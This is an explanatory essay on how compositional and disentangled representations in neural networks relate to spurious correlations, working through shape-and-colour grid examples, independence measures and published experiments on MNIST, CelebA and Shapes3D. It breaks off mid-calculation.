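# Compositional representations in neural networks as a remedy for spurious correlations

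## Spurious correlations, cross-bias generalization and the compositional proposal

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but breaks down where people later use the system. For example, if almost every training photograph of a snowmobile also shows snow, a neural network can score well by detecting snow, but it will then do badly on a snowmobile in a desert. One family of remedies changes the data, either by adding photographs of snowmobiles in unusual places or by giving more weight to the few already there. Another remedy is to use compositional representations. A network that handled the parts of a picture separately, such as the vehicle and the ground under it, should have no trouble when parts that appeared together in training no longer do, though how far this holds depends heavily on what "separately" means.

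### A grid of shapes and colours

In a toy version of the problem, each picture shows a single circle, triangle or square that is red, green or blue. Shape and colour are the two concepts, the properties that vary from picture to picture, and each has three concept values. The nine combinations form a 3 by 3 table called the concept grid. The network should sort the pictures by shape, with circles in class A, triangles in B and squares in C, but the training pictures include only red circles, green triangles and blue squares.

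| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle | training: A | A by shape, B by colour | A by shape, C by colour |
| triangle | B by shape, A by colour | training: B | B by shape, C by colour |
| square | C by shape, A by colour | C by shape, B by colour | training: C |

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook that grew out of a course at the University of Tübingen, uses shapes and colours in much the same way. It defines a cue as a property that varies across the data, such as colour, shape or size. Cues matter here because a network can use them to predict the label. Shape is the task cue, which the designer intends the network to use, and colour is the bias cue, which correlates with shape in training. When the cues line up perfectly, as they do here, the training set is called a diagonal dataset, and either cue alone gives 100% accuracy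 on it. The book adds that cues belong to the data and are independent of the model. A trained network therefore may not contain anything that corresponds to "colour".

A network can be described in two stages. The encoder turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$, called the representation or embedding. The readout turns those numbers into a prediction. It is usually linear, meaning that for each class $k$ it multiplies each number in $z$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the encoder and the readout together until the predictions match the labels.

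A network that classifies by shape and one that classifies by colour would both pass that training on the grid. If the test pictures are spread evenly over all nine cells, the shape network gets every cell right, while the colour network gets only the three diagonal cells right, which is no better than guessing. A rule for this problem assigns one of three classes to each of the nine cells. Training fixes the three diagonal cells and the other six can take any value, so $3^6 = 729$ different rules fit the training data perfectly. Most of them are so strange that nobody would expect a network to learn them, but the training data don't exclude any of them.

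This is underspecification. Mucsányi and colleagues define it as the situation in which several features each allow perfect training accuracy, so that the training set leaves open which of them the network should use. If the network ends up with the wrong one, they speak of misspecification. Their argument that cleverer analysis of the same data cannot help is simple and, on a strictly diagonal dataset, hard to escape. A user might want a shape classifier today and a colour classifier next month. The pictures and labels would be identical in both cases. The choice of task lives in the user's head, and someone who picked the task after training could always pick the cue the network had not learned. (In practice networks lean towards whichever cue is easier to learn, and a bias cue that wins in this way is a shortcut.)

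Testing which cue a network has learned therefore requires off-diagonal pictures. The textbook's procedure is to label these pictures once by shape and once by colour, and to compute the network's accuracy under each labelling. If accuracy is high under one labelling and near chance under the other, the network has learned the cue used for the first labelling.

### What changes between training and test

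Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, gave the problem a formal statement, and the textbook, which shares an author with that paper, follows a similar scheme. Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the target, the label to predict. The signal $S$ consists of the cues that are essential for recognizing $X$ as $Y$; for a frog, its shape and the pattern of its skin. The bias $B$ consists of cues that are not essential but correlate with $Y$, such as the swamp in which photographers tend to find frogs. An intervention separates the two: changing $B$ should leave $Y$ alone, and a frog that someone carries from a swamp into a desert is still a frog. Bahng and colleagues also assume that

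$$p(Y \mid X) = \int p(Y \mid S, B)\, p(S, B \mid X),$$

which means that the signal and the bias together contain everything in the picture that bears on the label.

They then sort learning problems by how the joint distribution of $S$, $B$ and $Y$ moves between training and test. In in-distribution generalization it does not move at all. This is the ordinary practice of splitting one collection of data at random. On the grid it would mean testing on fresh red circles, green triangles and blue squares, where the colour network scores 100% and nobody notices anything wrong. In cross-domain generalization the distribution of the bias itself changes, so that $p(B^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te})$, with $tr$ for training and $te$ for test. Frogs and birds that a network saw outdoors in training turn up indoors; on the grid, the shapes might turn up in yellow. Cross-bias generalization is the case that matters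 here:

$$B^{tr} \not\perp Y^{tr}, \qquad p(B^{tr}, Y^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te}, Y^{te}), \qquad p(B^{tr}) = p(B^{te}).$$

The bias and the target depend on each other in training. At test time that dependence changes, but each value of the bias is as common as before. If the training images show frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, the test images show frogs against the sky and birds in swamps. On the grid, each of the three colours still covers a third of the pictures but is paired with different shapes.

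The last condition ensures that the network has already seen the colour in training, so a failure must come from the combination. Mucsányi and colleagues are less strict. They require the network to see every cue value at least once in training, but they don't restrict the test distribution, which may have its own bias.

Neither version of cross-bias generalization requires the test combinations to be absent from training, only that their proportions change. Compositional generalization is narrower and stricter, because the model must be correct on combinations of familiar values that never occurred together in training. On a strictly diagonal grid, the two are the same for the six empty cells. If a few green circles are added to the training data, being correct on green circles still counts as cross-bias generalization but no longer as compositional generalization.

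Those few counterexamples can matter a great deal. Bahng and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits, Biased MNIST, in which each of the ten digits is assigned a background colour. A digit appears on its own colour with probability $\rho$ and on some other colour otherwise. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the experiments. With $\rho$ at 0.999, an ordinary network reached 100% accuracy on test pictures with the same bias, but 10.17% on a test set where colour matched digit only one time in ten, which is almost exactly the accuracy that using colour alone would give. Accuracy on the second test set rose to 48.55% with $\rho$ at 0.997, 88.05% at 0.99 and 98.41% at 0.85. The original collection has about 60,000 training pictures, so lowering $\rho$ from 0.999 to 0.99 increases the number of counterexamples from roughly sixty to six hundred. Chakraborty and Das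 consider the dataset simplistic because its only bias is an easily identified colour, and the exact figures should not be carried over to photographs. But they suggest that the perfectly diagonal case is a harsh idealization, and that we can learn little about it from results on nearly diagonal data.

The same problem is messier in photographs and sentences. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a classifier trained on images in which a monitor accompanies nearly every keyboard. Erasing the monitor from a picture lowers the score for "keyboard", while erasing only the keyboard leaves the score quite high. In language, a common task is deciding whether one sentence implies another, and a model can do well on much of the data by checking whether the two share their words. Such a model will wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies that the doctor paid the actor. Here the bias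 cue is the set of words and the task cue is the whole sentence, including word order, so the two cues are not separate in the way that shape and colour are.

The textbook also remarks that people use context to recognize things, which seems right. A monitor, for example, is decent evidence that a keyboard is nearby. Context becomes a problem when it counts for more than the object itself.

### The proposal

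Mucsányi and colleagues describe the compositional remedy in a short boxed aside. If a network treats semantically independent parts of the input independently when making a prediction, they write, spurious correlations "cannot arise by definition" and robust cross-bias generalization follows. They add that this is much more complicated to achieve in practice.

Compositional representations are appealing because they could let a network classify the green circle in the grid as A without ever having seen one. The encoder would put shape in some of its numbers and colour in others, with no mixing, and the readout would use only the shape numbers. Those numbers would be the same for a green circle as for a red one, so the readout would compute the same scores and answer A. The network would still need experience of circles and, for the encoder to keep the two sets of numbers apart, of green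 things.

The textbook gives no proof. It elsewhere defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence of cues, features or labels that happens during development and not in deployment. This is a property of the data, so no network can stop red from accompanying circles in a training set. The sensible reading is that the network's predictions would not depend on the bias cue. Whether the claim then holds depends on what "independently" means. If it means that the prediction of shape ignores colour, the claim is true but close to a restatement of the goal. If it means only that the encoder keeps shape and colour in separate numbers, the claim is much stronger and needs an argument, because a readout trained on the diagonal can fit its labels just as well from the colour numbers.

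Neither of the two works that the textbook cites here makes that argument or was meant to. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposes a way to score how closely one can rebuild the representation of a whole from representations of its parts. One of his experiments gives evidence against simply equating compositionality with good generalization. He trained 100 pairs of networks, in which one network described objects to the other in a code it developed itself. More compositional codes went with a smaller gap between training and test performance, but also with worse performance overall, often because the code was trivial (the same message for every object, for instance). Some pairs generalized well with codes that were not very compositional. Lake (2014), in his MIT doctoral thesis *Towards more human-like concept learning in machines*, studies how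 people learn a new concept from a single example, and models handwritten characters as small programs assembled from pen strokes. His approach combines compositionality with causality and the reuse of earlier learning. Both works give reasons to care about compositional structure, but they bear only indirectly on spurious correlations.

Bahng and colleagues considered a similar proposal three years before the textbook. They observe that if an algorithm could disentangle the bias from the signal, one could collapse the part of the representation that carries the bias in both training and test data, and a network trained on the rest would be free of that bias. They call this approach ideal but often unrealistic. For example, image networks rely heavily on texture, which is hard to separate from an object's shape. Bahng and colleagues therefore trained a network to differ from deliberately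 biased ones instead.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of compositionality comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Compositionality* (2004) describes the traditional view that the meaning of a complex expression is fixed by its structure and the meanings of its constituents. The principle is often credited to the logician Gottlob Frege. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn used it to challenge neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and explained it by mental representations with constituents, in which a word makes about the same contribution to every sentence where it occurs. They argued that network models do not require such structure, and so could at best describe the machinery on which a symbolic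 mind runs. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, object that later researchers have mostly tested whether networks behave systematically, while the original argument concerned their representations. The same distinction applies to the grid, where a correct answer on a green circle is behaviour, but the textbook's claim is about how the network arrives at that answer.

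Applied to pictures rather than sentences, the principle would require "red" to contribute the same thing to a red circle as to a red square. It doesn't specify what the parts are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Compositionality* makes this point about language, where one can treat "sleeps" as a single unit or divide it into "sleep" and a present tense. Lake's definition also deliberately leaves the type and quality of the parts unspecified. Somebody wrote down the parts for the grid in advance, but nobody has done so for a frog in a swamp, and it is not obvious whether its skin pattern belongs with its shape or its texture.

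Even with an agreed list of parts, the proposal raises harder questions. In what sense are shape and colour independent if one determines the other in every training picture? Does representing them separately protect the prediction, or does it only make protection possible, with something else needed to make the readout use shape? How would an encoder have to represent shape and colour so that a linear readout fitted on a few cells of the grid worked on the rest, and would ordinary training produce that arrangement or spoil it? How could anyone measure such structure in a network whose parts nobody designed, and how much of it do existing networks have?

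## What independence between parts can mean when the data correlate them

Every circle in the diagonal training set is red, so knowing an object's shape there tells you its colour. Most people would still call shape and colour independent, because someone could paint a circle green. These statements are compatible because "independent" has several meanings, four of which matter for the compositional proposal. Much of the research has enforced one kind of independence in order to obtain another.

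### Four meanings on one grid

Two parts can vary separately in the world if someone can change one without changing the other. Shape and colour can, even when the training data correlate them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated in any sample of people, although anyone can picture a tall person with small feet. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives an example from text. If reviews that mention pizza tend to be positive and reviews that mention sushi tend to be negative, the food word helps to predict the sentiment, even though swapping one word for the other would not change the sentiment.

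Parts are statistically independent in a dataset if the frequency of each combination is the product of its parts' frequencies, so that $p(s, c) = p(s)\,p(c)$ for every shape $s$ and colour $c$. When pictures fill the grid evenly, each cell contains $1/9 = 1/3 \times 1/3$ of them, so the condition holds. In the diagonal set, independence would require a ninth of the pictures to be green circles, but there are none.

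Independence can also mean that the parts of the encoder's representation share no information. Suppose the representation consists of two codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that one readout predicts the shape from $z_1$ while another predicts the colour from $z_2$. The codes share no information if, over the dataset, knowing $z_1$ doesn't help to guess $z_2$.

Finally, a prediction is invariant to colour if repainting the object never changes the prediction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls this counterfactual invariance. If $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been had some irrelevant property taken the value $z$, the definition requires that $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$. Whether such predictions stay accurate when the correlation changes needs a separate proof.

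On its most natural reading, the textbook's proposal assumes parts that vary separately in the world and requires invariant predictions. Neither can be observed in a fixed set of images. So many methods use statistical independence and shared information probably because these can at least be estimated from data.

On the grid, the meanings come apart. A network that classifies by shape has invariant predictions, and yet on the diagonal set its shape code reveals the colour perfectly. The opposite failure is stranger. Take the rule that classifies the diagonal correctly and gives every other picture the class that matches neither its shape nor its colour:

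| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle | A | C | B |
| triangle | C | B | A |
| square | B | A | C |

This is one of the 729 rules that fit the training data. Each class appears once in every column, so over an evenly filled grid the prediction is statistically independent of the colour. If an object is known only to be green, A, B and C are still equally likely. But changing an object's colour always changes the prediction.

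Codes that share no information can also fail to match the parts. Suppose the shapes $s$ and colours $c$ are each numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the codes are $z_1 = s + c$ and $z_2 = s + 2c$, both modulo 3. On the evenly filled grid, each of the nine pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ occurs equally often, so the codes share no information. Together they determine the picture's shape and colour, since $z_2 - z_1$ modulo 3 gives the colour, and subtracting that from $z_1$ gives the shape. But each code depends on both shape and colour.

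### Mutual information and conditional mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables $U$ and $V$ with discrete values it is

$$I(U; V) = \sum_{u, v} p(u, v) \log_2 \frac{p(u, v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}.$$

The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. The sum averages the logarithm of that fraction over all pairs, giving the mutual information in bits. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent, as shape and colour are on the evenly filled grid. On the diagonal set it is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which is all the uncertainty about the shape.

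Conditional mutual information makes the same comparison separately for each value of a third variable $W$ and averages the results:

$$I(U; V \mid W) = \sum_{w} p(w) \sum_{u, v} p(u, v \mid w) \log_2 \frac{p(u, v \mid w)}{p(u \mid w)\,p(v \mid w)}.$$

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of chocolate and Nobel prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, but wealth largely explains the link, so the two share less information given wealth. Conditioning can also increase shared information. Under the odd rule in the table above, prediction and colour share no information overall, but among circles colour determines the prediction, so given the shape they share the full 1.58 bits.

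These definitions imply that codes sharing no information cannot fully represent correlated parts. If $z_1$ determined the shape and $z_2$ determined the colour, the codes would share at least as much information as the shape and colour do. Funke and colleagues prove that if $I(s_1; s_2) > 0$ for two attributes $s_1$ and $s_2$, enforcing $I(z_1; z_2) = 0$ makes at least one code lose information about its own attribute, however well the model is trained.

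Conditional independence avoids the contradiction. Veitch and colleagues show that the kind of independence an invariant predictor must satisfy depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. A film's rating shapes the text of its review, so there the label causes the input, and an invariant prediction must be independent of an irrelevant property, such as the film's genre, given the label. The text of a product review influences how many readers vote it helpful, so there the input causes the label. In that case, if an outside cause links the label to the irrelevant property, the prediction must be independent of the property without conditioning on the label. The grid is like the film reviews, because an object's shape determines its pixels.

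Either independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it. Veitch and colleagues report that enforcing the right one worked well on text, but Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences places any bound on how often a binary prediction would stay the same after an intervention. In one of their examples, $Z$ is a coin toss, $U$ is a second, hidden toss, and $Y$ is 1 if the two differ. $Y$ is independent of $Z$, but turning over only the first coin always changes $Y$. A network that passes an independence test may therefore still depend on colour, and the only way to find out is to change the colour.

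### Two correlated numbers seen through noise

Funke and colleagues calculated how much each kind of independence reduces performance in a problem small enough to solve exactly. Two numbers $s_1$ and $s_2$ follow a Gaussian distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in training is 0.8. The model receives only noisy versions, $x_1 = s_1 + n_1$ and $x_2 = s_2 + n_2$, where the noise terms are independent and have variance 0.1 (the value that reproduces the printed results). It estimates both numbers, and its score is the share of their variance that the estimates explain.

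With nothing but squared error to minimize, the best estimate is $\hat{s} = Mx$ with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.14 \\ 0.14 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix is the covariance of the two numbers, and the second adds the noise. The estimate of $s_1$ is therefore $0.81x_1 + 0.14x_2$. The model uses $x_2$ because $x_1$ is noisy and the two numbers usually move together, so $x_2$ is further evidence about $s_1$. In training this explains 91.9% of the variance. Once the correlation is gone, the mean squared error for each number is

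$$(1 - 0.81)^2 + 0.14^2 + 0.1\,(0.81^2 + 0.14^2) \approx 0.124,$$

so the explained share drops to 87.6%.

If we now require the codes to share no information, they must be uncorrelated, since the variables are Gaussian. The model therefore has to subtract part of $x_2$ from $x_1$. The best estimate of $s_1$ under this constraint is $1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$, which explains 69.8% of the variance in training and 65.0% without the correlation. The two estimates cannot both be accurate, because they are uncorrelated in training while the numbers they estimate have a correlation of 0.8.

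Conditional independence requires $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0$ and $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_2) = 0$. The codes $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$ satisfy both. Once $s_1$ is known, the only uncertainty left in $x_1$ is its own noise, which is independent of $x_2$. Each readout then shrinks its code by a factor of $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$ to allow for the noise, and the result is 90.9% with or without the correlation. Funke and colleagues print the identity matrix for this case, which would give 90.0%. Both matrices satisfy conditional independence, because rescaling a code doesn't affect it, but the 90.9% they print corresponds to the matrix with shrinkage.

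| Requirement on the codes | Estimate of $s_1$ | Explained, correlation 0.8 | Explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0.81x_1 + 0.14x_2$ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| no shared information | $1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| none shared given either number | $0.91x_1$ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Plain regression uses the correlation, which is the best policy for the training distribution when the inputs are noisy. Ignoring the correlation loses one percentage point there. If the noise were zero, $M$ would be the identity matrix and ignoring the correlation would lose nothing. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how far the correlation will move. Plain regression stays ahead as long as the correlation in use is above about 0.61, but at a correlation of −0.8 it explains only 83.3%. A network that handles the parts separately discards real evidence, and it gains only if that evidence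 later becomes misleading.

### Digits and faces

Neural networks have no such formula, so Funke and colleagues trained an encoder against a second network, the discriminator. The encoder produces one code per attribute. From each small batch of training pictures, the procedure selects those with the same value of one attribute, such as all the circles, and shuffles their codes for the other attributes among them. The discriminator learns to distinguish the shuffled combinations from real ones, and the encoder learns to prevent this. If the discriminator fails, the codes share no information beyond what the common value explains. The method needs attributes with discrete values, and it requires more computation as the number of attributes and values grows.

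Conditional independence also needs exceptions to the correlation. In the strictly diagonal set, all the circles are red, so shuffling colour codes among them only swaps one red for another. An encoder that put colour in the shape code and shape in the colour code would satisfy the condition equally well. Conditional independence can remove other information that the codes share within a cell, but it cannot resolve this underspecification.

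In the first of the larger experiments, each image showed two handwritten MNIST digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8 partly covered by grey blotches. Matching pairs were more common in training, with correlations of up to 0.9. An 8 can look like a 3 under a blotch, so the neighbouring digit was useful evidence. The encoder produced ten numbers, five for each digit. Models trained plainly or for unconditional independence lost accuracy when the correlation shifted at test time, while models trained for conditional independence stayed consistent. With little occlusion, plain training already did well, as the Gaussian example predicts.

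The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the labels "male" and "smiling". Funke and colleagues selected images so that the correlation between the labels was 0.8, which meant that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each group, on images with the same correlation as in training.

| Training | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
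|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| unconditional independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

Conditional independence halved the error on non-smiling men and roughly doubled it on the common groups. If each label splits the images about evenly, the common groups make up 90% of the images, and plain training has a lower overall error than conditional independence, about 8% against 10%. If all four groups were equally common, plain training would have the higher error, about 23% against 16%. Unconditional independence overcorrects, as the negative weight did in the Gaussian example, and has higher error on the common groups than on the rare ones. Even the best of the three methods leaves a gap of 16 points between smiling and non-smiling men, so it reduced the dependence without removing it.

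*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) considers a condition that these experiments had not tested, in which a label covers several distinct kinds of thing. Suppose class A contained both discs and rings, with most discs red and most rings green. Within class A, colour would then be evidence about the kind of object. To make the codes independent given the class, the encoder would have to blur the difference between discs and rings or lose some of the colour information. That would hurt classification if rings are easy to confuse with something in class B.

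Hu and Chen tested this by training a network to classify coloured digits as even or odd, with colour correlated with both the label and individual digits. When they reversed the correlations at test time, plain training reached 79.2% accuracy, conditioning on the label 58.5%, and unconditional independence 56.9%. Their method, which searches for the hidden kinds during training and conditions on those, reached 85.2%. They designed the test to contain the problem that their method solves, so it does not overturn the earlier results on faces. But a user who has only coarse labels can't easily tell which situation applies, and the wrong choice here lowered accuracy by about twenty points compared with plain training.

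### What models without labels learn from correlated data

Everything so far relied on labels for both parts. Older research tried to find the parts without labels, usually with a variational autoencoder. This network compresses each picture into a few numbers, the latent coordinates, and reconstructs the picture from them. Training also pushes the coordinates towards a fixed distribution in which they are independent of each other. The goal was a disentangled representation, with one concept in each coordinate. The test datasets nearly always contained every combination of concepts equally often.

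Träuble and colleagues studied simple scenes in which two properties, such as an object's size and the angle of view, tended to rise together. The probability of a pair of values was proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the gap between them on a common scale, so a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The researchers trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision, using six autoencoder variants on three image datasets.

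They also proved that the training objective penalizes separation. A model with independent coordinates, one for each concept, would generate every combination, including those that never occur in the data. On the diagonal grid, it would give each real combination a probability of 1/9 instead of the 1/3 it has in the data, which lowers the log-likelihood by $\log_2 3$ bits per picture. A model can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates mix the correlated concepts.

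The experiments agreed with the proof. Träuble and colleagues scored how hard it was to tell two concepts apart from the coordinates (higher scores mean more mixing). For size and angle in Shapes3D, a collection of rendered scenes, the score was 0.08 without correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation strengthened, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller in the other two collections (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16, at the strongest correlation). When size and angle were mixed, one coordinate followed the line along which they rose together, and another captured the small departures from it.

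More structure survived than these scores suggest, because coordinates can mix two concepts while the plane they span keeps them apart. Träuble and colleagues took the model with the cleanest representation of the 180 trained at the strongest correlation on Shapes3D, and found that it correctly reconstructed scenes with combinations of size and angle that had effectively zero probability in training. In the plane of the two mixed coordinates, training pictures of equal size lay along lines, as did those of equal angle, and the unseen combinations fell where those lines would meet if extended. This skewed grid resembles what a later section defines as linear factorization. The evidence is mostly visual and comes from selected models, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that a readout trained on the correlated data would use the right direction.

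This also explains why the repair needed few labels. With 100 labelled pictures, a linear correction of the two coordinates reduced the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15. The linear correction failed in some settings, for example when a concept such as colour had no natural order. Another remedy was to train on pairs of pictures that differed in a single concept, without labelling which one. This often separated the concepts perfectly, even though the pairs had the same correlation.

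### Asking only that every combination be possible

If independence is too much to ask of correlated data, a method can ask for less. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require only that any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of another, however rarely. The support of a distribution, written $\mathcal{S}$, is the set of values with a probability above zero. It factorizes if

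$$\mathcal{S}(p(z_1, \dots, z_k)) = \mathcal{S}(p(z_1)) \times \dots \times \mathcal{S}(p(z_k)),$$

so that with two coordinates the possible points fill a whole rectangle. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible, and that is enough.

To train for this, Roth and colleagues take a batch of pictures and combine the first coordinate of each picture's representation with the second coordinate of every other's. They measure the distance from each combination to the nearest real representation in the batch, and the penalty is the largest of those distances. They repeat this for every pair of coordinates. A reconstruction term stops the encoder from shrinking all the representations to a point.

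A grid with one green circle among a thousand red ones can meet the requirement, as long as the other empty cells also get a few pictures. The strictly diagonal grid fails because separate codes for shape and colour would allow nine combinations, and only three occur. In that case the penalty discourages separate codes, and the encoder can satisfy it by storing shape and colour together in one coordinate and keeping the other constant.

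Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models and scored them with DCI disentanglement, which is high when each coordinate helps to predict only one concept (100 is perfect). On Shapes3D, adding the penalty to a standard variational autoencoder raised the median score from 70.7 to 91.2 without correlations, from 37.1 to 47.9 with three correlated pairs of concepts, and from 38.0 to 63.5 when one concept correlated with all the others. On the other two collections, with one correlated pair, it raised the scores from 9.5 to 19.7 and from 20.5 to 28.4. The penalty improved prediction of the concepts more when the training and test correlations differed more.

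The strongest pairwise correlations in these experiments used $\sigma = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives opposite extremes a relative weight of $e^{-50}$. No dataset of realistic size would contain a picture that combines them, so for practical purposes the data violated the assumption behind the penalty. The penalty helped anyway, so its success cannot depend entirely on that assumption. But in Hu and Chen's test with coloured digits, the same idea reached 66.5%, again below plain training.

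*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) also gives a causal argument for the requirement. If neither of two coordinates affects the other, a common cause can make some combinations of their values rare but, under a mild condition, cannot rule them out. The paper also claims a converse, which *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) restates and examines, but the converse is false in its full generality. The claim is that, among bounded representations with the same information, only one has a support that factorizes, apart from reordering the coordinates and relabelling the values within each. But if points fill a square, we can rotate the middle of the square by an angle that shrinks to zero at the edge. The points still fill the square and no information is lost, but the new coordinates mix the original ones.

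Stronger assumptions rule out such twists. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves that, under its model of how concepts generate the input, bounded concepts can be recovered up to order, shift and scale, even when they are correlated, if the support of every pair factorizes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) places a geometric constraint on the generating process, assumes the shape of the support is known, and recovers the concepts up to the symmetries of that shape.

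More recent methods don't constrain the distribution of the parts. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that mixing parts of different representations still gives valid results, without penalizing correlation. On versions of Shapes3D modelled on those of Roth and colleagues, the model's DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three correlated pairs, where the earlier methods had lost much of their score. Each figure comes from three training runs on a dataset of simple rendered scenes.

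Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) develop a theory of this approach in *Mechanistic Independence*. They define parts by how they act on the input, so the definition doesn't depend on how often combinations occur. In the strictest version, two parts are independent if they never affect the same pixel. Weaker versions allow some overlap or require only that the effects add up. Matthes and colleagues prove that such conditions can identify the parts even when the data correlate them. The strict condition suits separate objects, though shadows, reflections and partial occlusion break it. Shape and colour are a worse fit, because they affect the same pixels and the effect of a colour depends on where the shape is. The theory also assumes that each part can vary at least slightly on its own, whatever the values of the others, but in a strictly diagonal dataset neither shape nor colour does.

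## Why independent treatment blocks some spurious correlations and not others

If a network's prediction depends on an object's shape and not on its colour, its accuracy stays the same when the shapes start to appear in other colours. This claim in the compositional proposal has a short proof and needs no experiment. But the proof concerns the prediction, while most compositional methods work on the representation.

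### The proof and its assumptions

Let $s$ be the value of the task cue and $b$ the value of the bias cue. Let $p(s, b)$ be the share of pictures in one cell of the grid and $r(s, b)$ the error rate there, so that the total error is the sum of $p(s, b)\,r(s, b)$ over all cells. Suppose that the correct label depends on $s$ alone, and that the prediction does too. Then every cell in a row has the same error rate $r(s)$, and

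$$\sum_{s, b} p(s, b)\, r(s) = \sum_s q(s)\, r(s), \qquad q(s) = \sum_b p(s, b).$$

Here $q(s)$ is how common the shape $s$ is overall. Repainting the objects moves pictures along their rows, which changes neither $q(s)$ nor $r(s)$, so the total error stays the same. This holds even if the pictures move into cells that were empty in training.

For example, suppose a network that ignores colour misclassifies 2% of circles, 5% of triangles and 11% of squares. If the shapes are equally common, its error is 6%, whether all the circles are red or only a third of them are. But if squares make up 80% of the pictures and the other shapes 10% each, the error rises to 9.5%. The proof therefore holds only if the frequencies of the task cue stay fixed. (Bahng and colleagues' definition of cross-bias generalization instead fixes the frequencies of the bias cue, which the proof doesn't require.) If the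 shape frequencies change, the error still cannot exceed that of the worst row, here squares at 11%.

The other assumption is that the label doesn't depend on colour. If green circles were reassigned to class B, a network that ignores colour would get them wrong. The premise about the prediction also rules out a network that classifies by shape but recognises shapes less reliably in yellow, because its error rate varies along the row. If the rates within each row differ by at most $\delta$, repainting changes the total error by at most $\delta$, since it only changes the weights used to average each row's rates.

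The proof guarantees that the error is stable, but the error can still be high. For example, a network that labels every picture A ignores colour completely but is wrong two-thirds of the time.

*Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (2021) makes a related argument for networks with several outputs. Its example is a person holding something in each hand. A fork in the left hand suggests a knife or a spoon in the right. But anyone who can see a spoon in the right hand will answer "a spoon" with or without a view of the left. The paper's condition is that each part of the output depends only on its own part of the input. For a network that reports both shape and colour,

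$$P(Y_1, Y_2 \mid X_1, X_2) = P(Y_1 \mid X_1)\, P(Y_2 \mid X_2).$$

Training on red circles and green squares can make a network good at recognizing circles and at recognizing green. If it is right 95% of the time on each, multiplying those accuracies gives about a 90% chance that it gets both right on a green circle, which it has never seen. This calculation holds only if the trained network treats shape and color independently, and a network can fit the training data without doing so.

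### Separate codes and a readout that follows colour

A grid with two shapes and two colours shows how this happens. The example is an original calculation, not a published result. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a circle and $-1$ for a square, and let $b$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for green. The encoder produces the representation $z = (s, 2b)$. Its first coordinate encodes only the shape, and its second encodes only the colour.

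The training data are diagonal. Red circles sit at $(1, 2)$ with the label plus, and green squares at $(-1, -2)$ with the label minus. A linear readout $w$ computes the score $w \cdot z$, and the sign of the score is the prediction. Many readouts fit these two points, including $(1, 0)$, which uses only shape, and $(0, 1)$, which uses only colour. A standard way to choose among them is to maximize the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. This amounts to finding the shortest $w$ with $w \cdot (1, 2) \geq 1$, and the shortest such vector points straight along $(1, 2)$:

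$$w = \tfrac{1}{5}(1, 2), \qquad w \cdot (1, -2) = \tfrac{1}{5}(1 - 4) = -0.6.$$

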